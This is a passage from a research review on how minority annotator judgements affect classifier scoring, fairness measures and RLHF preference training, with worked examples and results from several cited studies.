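Scoring the same decisions against the votes barely changes the order of the systems, as the middle column shows. The order changes much more in the last column, where systems can express uncertainty. Mario_3 was probably overconfident, since its cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 1.95, compared with 0.80 for SINAI_3. The soft ranking is therefore a poor guide to whose decisions more annotators would accept, and its difference from the first column is weak evidence that the best model for the majority is a poor one for everyone else.

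It does show that a developer may not have to choose. The CIC-SDS.KN team trained on the share of annotators who called each tweet sexist, then flagged tweets whose predicted share was above 0.5, and did well on all three scores. Its F1 score against majority labels was 0.78, compared with 0.81 for Mario_3, which used larger models and extra hate speech data.

Accuracy may also matter more than expressing uncertainty. On a scale where 1 means reproducing the annotators' votes exactly, a model that always predicted the majority vote correctly would have scored 0.69, while the best real system, which could express uncertainty, scored 0.64.

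The hard evaluation also left out the 269 of 2,076 test tweets (13%) that had no majority label. These tweets divided annotators most evenly, and a model could handle all of them badly without lowering its accuracy score.

Soft scores can also give conflicting results. CLassifiers_3 came second on the official soft score but would have been 22nd of 54 on cross-entropy. In the ten-comment example, predicting 0.44 minimises cross-entropy against the vote shares. Predicting 0.20 minimises the absolute difference, because it is exactly right for seven comments, even though it is badly wrong for the three that everyone found offensive.

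In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced cross-entropy with distances of this kind in another competition, citing earlier work that found cross-entropy counterintuitive. One team trained its model to minimize the absolute difference and tied for first place at predicting vote shares for irony.

The 2025 competition dropped majority labels. One task was to predict the distribution of votes, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The second task addresses a complaint from the previous round. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes a per-annotator model that did no better than an ordinary one on F1 and cross-entropy, and argues that those scores measure the overall level of disagreement and miss individual perspectives.

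The same four teams led both 2025 tasks, and the top three calculated the distribution of answers from their predictions for individual annotators. Individuals were harder to predict. A baseline that always guessed the most common answer came eighth on the first task and fifth on the second, partly because one team ahead of it entered only the first. On irony, this baseline was wrong about 32% of the time, compared with 29% for the winning system. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so these results don't show how well the systems would predict new people.

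A model's score on clear questions can be a poor guide to its performance on contested ones. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested AI models on five questions about 300 TikTok posts. Among three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, the middle one did worst on the two questions that people mostly agreed on. But it came closest to the human vote shares on whether a post was intolerant, with a squared error of 0.12, against 0.20 for the largest. The paper doesn't compare the models with a constant guess, so the middle model may have come closest simply by giving answers near the average.

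### When a higher ratio helps nobody

A fairness ratio can also rise because of an undesirable change. The table shows three ways to raise the ratio of a model that scores 0.60 for one group and 0.80 for another.

| Change | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Only the better-served group loses | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Only the worse-served group gains | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
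| Both groups lose | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The change in the last row hurts everyone, yet it gets the highest ratio. It also has the smallest difference between the scores, so using the difference instead wouldn't help.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality partly by making a model arbitrarily worse for the groups it serves better. The paper distinguishes this from a trade in which one group's loss makes another's gain possible. Many people would accept moving from 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.68 and 0.76 if it were the only way to help the worse-served group. That argument cannot justify the result in the second row of the table, where the better-served group's loss benefits nobody.

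The ratio that Kurniawan's team used also doesn't show which side is worse off. A model that scores 0.60 for seniors and 0.80 for everyone else gets the same ratio as one with those scores reversed. The ratio could therefore rise because the model improved for people outside the group, if it had been serving them worse.

Levelling down is unlikely to be the main explanation for the fairness gain on the legal requests. If the model had only got worse for the better-served people, overall performance should have fallen, but it rose. Kurniawan and colleagues also report that the noticeable differences by group and area of law followed the overall trend in performance, but they don't give the scores inside and outside each group. Some groups could still have got worse results, because the fairness score uses the charity's weights, while the overall score pools all the requests. A small group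 can therefore have a large effect on fairness and almost none on performance.

To rule out levelling down, a study has to report the scores inside and outside each group, before and after the change, and the number of texts behind each score. If the model makes decisions, the study should also report false alarm rates. Gupta and colleagues came close by reporting recall for each targeted group, which showed that every group had gained. A study of minority labels should also calculate these figures against both the majority vote and the vote shares. In the ten-comment example, a reader who saw only one of these comparisons would misjudge the loss from the higher temperature.

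### Fairness to annotators who dissent

Some researchers measure fairness to the annotators themselves. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues compared a model's accuracy at predicting labels from the quarter of annotators who agreed least often with the majority to its accuracy at predicting everyone else's. By this measure, a model is fair if it predicts both groups' labels equally well.

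The paper compares three models: one trained on majority votes, one with a separate head for each annotator, and its own design, which adds a learned vector for each annotator to the representation of the text. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the two sets of annotators, and the average F1 score when every annotator counts equally.

| Dataset | Measure | Majority vote | Annotator heads | New design |
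|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | Accuracy gap | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Offensive tweets | Average F1 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | Accuracy gap | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Irony | Average F1 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | Accuracy gap | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Toxic tweets | Average F1 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

The researchers conclude that combining labels makes models unfair to people who dissent. Part of this result is true by definition, because the researchers sorted annotators by how often their labels matched the majority's. A model that predicts the majority label perfectly must be less accurate for the quarter who agreed least.

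The annotator heads may be a case of levelling down. They halved the gap on offensive tweets, but their average F1 was five points lower than the majority-vote model's. This isn't conclusive, because the gap is measured in accuracy rather than F1, and the researchers report only the gaps, not the accuracies behind them. There is stronger evidence that the new design helped, because it reduced the gap and raised the average.

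The fairness result also depends on which annotators are compared. The researchers also compared the quarter of annotators who had labelled the fewest texts with everyone else. On offensive tweets, the gap was 0.03 for the majority-vote model, 0.14 for the annotator heads and 0.06 for the new design. The heads were therefore fairer to people who often dissented but less fair to people who had labelled few texts.

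A model can improve on this measure even if the dissenting labels have no value. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate real disagreement from noise. When they added artificial annotators who always voted against the majority, the new design learned to represent them differently from annotators who always voted with it. An annotator who labels everything offensive is also easy to predict, and the measure counts correct predictions of that person's labels as greater fairness to someone with a minority view.

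Even when the dissent is sincere, the people a text is about may not benefit. Suppose one annotator on each panel always dismisses insults about disabled people as jokes. A model that learns this habit becomes fairer to the annotator but does nothing for disabled people. If the dissenter is the only person who recognises an insult, a system that takes the majority of the predicted labels will still overrule them. When the researchers combined their models' predictions this way, the F1 scores against majority labels stayed within 1.5 points of the majority-vote model's on all three datasets. Preserving the dissenters' views therefore reduced agreement with the majority by little or nothing, probably because most final decisions stayed the same. To make a difference to disabled people, the platform would also have to change how it turns those predictions into a decision.

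## Minority judgements in preference training

Unlike classifiers, chat models learn partly from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People disagree about these choices too, so developers again have to decide what to do with minority judgements. Muhumuza and colleagues found that hate speech classifiers were overconfident on contested posts. They suspect that chat training has the same problem, but they stress that this is a hypothesis and that they tested only classifiers.

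### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers to prompts. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model usually learns from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, $d=r_A-r_B$:

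$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

If a share $p$ of annotators chose A, the average loss is

$$-p\log P-(1-p)\log(1-P).$$

This is the soft-label loss again, and it is smallest when $P=p$. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of the vote share:

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For an 80/20 split, the gap is $\log 4$, or 1.39. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for groups with different preferences, showing that a single reward model fits the groups' average preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data.

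A reward model trained on every individual choice already resembles a classifier trained on soft labels. If it were trained on majority votes instead, the best gap between the two responses' scores would be infinite, so the scores would move apart until something else in training stopped them. Reshaping the vote shares with a temperature $\tau$ divides the best gap by $\tau$.

The effect on the chat model also depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting. Ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{d/\beta}$. The table assumes an 80/20 split and a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training.

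| Temperature | Reward gap | How often the model gives the minority's answer, $\beta=1$ | The same, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 6% | Practically never |
| 1 | 1.39 | 20% | About once in a million |
| 2 | 0.69 | 33% | About once in a thousand |
| Very high | 0 | 50% | 50% |

For a single pair, extra weight moves the model towards indifference but never makes it prefer the minority's answer. Doubling the temperature in that case has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a developer could get the same result without changing the votes. A real reward model also pools similar pairs, as the classifier did with the ten similar comments, so extra weight can sometimes change which answer the model prefers. Where this happens depends on which pairs the model fails to tell apart rather than on who needs protection.

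### More than two answers

The result for one pair doesn't carry over to larger sets of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways the data don't record, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

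Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average, every choice kept | Average after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% and 60% | 60% | 100% |
| B | 40% and 100% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 40% and 0% | 20% | 0% |

Majority vote puts A first, but keeping every choice puts the minority's favourite, B, first, so minority choices can change the winner. But B wins only because everyone prefers it to C, and A would have won if the developer had never included C. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport.

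A more basic problem is that choices don't show how much people care. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the richer customers are 80% of the total and each lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain twenty. Mentioning the grant would bring an average gain of 3.2 units per customer, but 80% of customers would vote against it.

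Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has. A temperature can't recover it either, because the vote would be 80 to 20 whether the grant was worth two units or twenty to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

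Their proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wider range where people are likely to disagree. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Judging answers by the bottom of the predicted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The model therefore picked up disagreement without being given its source, but this disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than two social groups.

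### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, gives groups weight regardless of their size. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. It then trains one chat model $\pi$ to maximise the average reward of whichever group $u$ is doing worst:

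$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_u(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 played annotators with opposing tastes. With ten majority users for every minority user, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standards, preferred each trained chat model's answers to the original model's. The figures are averages over three pairs of groups.

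| Training | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

The 12-point gain over the ten-to-one model probably overstates the benefit of MaxMin-RLHF. The paper appears to have trained its reward models on groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison. There the minority gains about four points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts per pair of groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later showed that MaxMin-RLHF's answers get worse for the minority as the minority's share of the data shrinks. A separate reward model for a small group has little training data, much as NUTMEG had difficulty recovering a small group's answers from few votes.

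MaxMin-RLHF also has to compare one group's rewards with another's. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry choices determine scores only up to an added constant. Adding five to all of one group's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off. The paper also points out that sorting unlabelled users into groups is hopeless when each may provide only one comparison.

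Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, compare losses instead of rewards. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the chat model itself and skips the separate reward model. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average loss on group $g$'s choices, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L_g(\pi).$$

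During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high so far. The researchers tested a variant on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model. Compared with ordinary training, the variant raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the difference in loss between the best- and worst-served countries.

This result provides little evidence about dissenters within a country, because the researchers treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one. The prompt also named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each.

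The same objective could give more weight to noisy labels if it were applied to individual choices. A group that splits evenly on every question has a loss of at least 0.69 however well the model fits it, while a unanimous group's loss can fall almost to zero. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the divided group, even if its members were just careless.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for each group. It trains a specialised reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce those models' scores. It defines groups by how common a preference is, so they may not match social groups.

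| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
| Reweighting | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

Most of the minority's gain was available from reweighting. On the DSP data it cost the majority about two points, which PAFO avoided.

Unlike changing a temperature, weighting groups can change which answer ranks first. If a fifth of annotators belong to a group that always prefers B, a developer who gives that group more than half the total weight will put B ahead. But with one score for everyone, this would override the majority's preference. PAFO's model receives each user's ID and past choices, which probably helps it predict both groups well. A chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer couldn't use that information.

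Whether a small group should have such influence depends partly on the role annotators play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from those who hold authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Extra weight for a group that supplies evidence makes sense only where the group knows something that others miss. When annotators hold authority, a group's size normally matters, although some people think minority groups should have some influence even when they are too small to qualify for representation.

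### Tests with real annotators

The most direct test would be to train one copy of a chat model on majority votes and another on every annotator's choices, then ask people from each group which copy's answers they prefer. None of the studies below does this, so the claim that keeping minority choices makes a chat model fairer is still inferred from classifiers, mainly the one trained on Australian legal requests.

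Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response. They then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement between raters in five ways.

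| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the methods may have left different amounts of training data. Annotators gave 5,475 toxicity ratings to 1,761 responses and disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so the unanimous set probably had only about 260 responses.

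Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves only one rating per response. This suggests that the number of ratings isn't the whole explanation. But it doesn't show that the dissenters' views mattered, because averaging three ratings also cancels some of the errors in them.

The outcome was also toxicity rather than fairness, and a model can become less toxic overall while still suiting one group much better than another. When the researchers trained separate models on different groups' ratings, the model trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than the one trained on men's. The model trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than the one trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, and Black participants had rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants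 did. The lower score for the model trained on Black participants' ratings may therefore partly reflect a difference between their standard and GPT-4o-mini's.

In preference data too, demographics may reveal little about individuals. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used ratings from nearly 1,400 people in PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Some people use the whole scale from 0 to 100 and others only part of it, so Raj adjusted a shared reward model's scores to each person's habits. This reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Of six personal traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically significant link with these habits, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's baseline scores. The adjustment doesn't help when someone prefers the answer that the shared model scores lower, because stretching or shifting the scale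 doesn't change the order of the answers.

Much of the disagreement in preference data may have little to do with social groups. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements into ten categories and traces most of them to causes such as vague prompts and response style. Someone who likes short answers may be repeatedly outvoted without belonging to any group that fairness measures cover. Such votes are not simply noise, but keeping them wouldn't obviously make a model fairer. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) presents a version of DPO for image generators that identifies minority labels and reduces their influence, on the grounds that they make the model worse.

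### Judging what counts as fair

Developers can also ask people what fair treatment is and train a model on the answers. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. The annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. Their own opinions differed significantly by age, politics and education, but not by gender, race or LGBTQ+ identity. For example, the odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower for people whose education ended with high school than for people with a bachelor's degree.

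The researchers then trained classifiers on different groups' labels. Because they lacked data, they used annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, not the annotators' own opinions. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two possible labels, so guessing gets 50%. Training on a group's own labels didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group. When tested on non-White annotators' labels, the model trained on labels from the same group scored 55.6%, while the one trained on White annotators' labels scored 58.4%.

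Lerner and colleagues trained a model on each group's labels and combined the models' outputs by vote. This worked better than training a single model on all the labels.

| Annotators whose labels the model predicts | Single model | Vote of the group models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-White | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| White | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Under 38 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 38 and over | 61.3% | 66.0% |

The researchers present the vote as a way to give marginalised groups more representation, and it significantly improved accuracy for eight of the nine groups they tested. But it also widened the gaps between groups. Accuracy rose for non-White annotators but rose more for White annotators, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points. The gap between the age groups grew from 5.5 to 10.4 points.

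Even the overall gain may not come from representing the groups equally, since combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of what each was trained on. Training the same number of models on random sets of annotators and having them vote would show how much of the gain came from the grouping.
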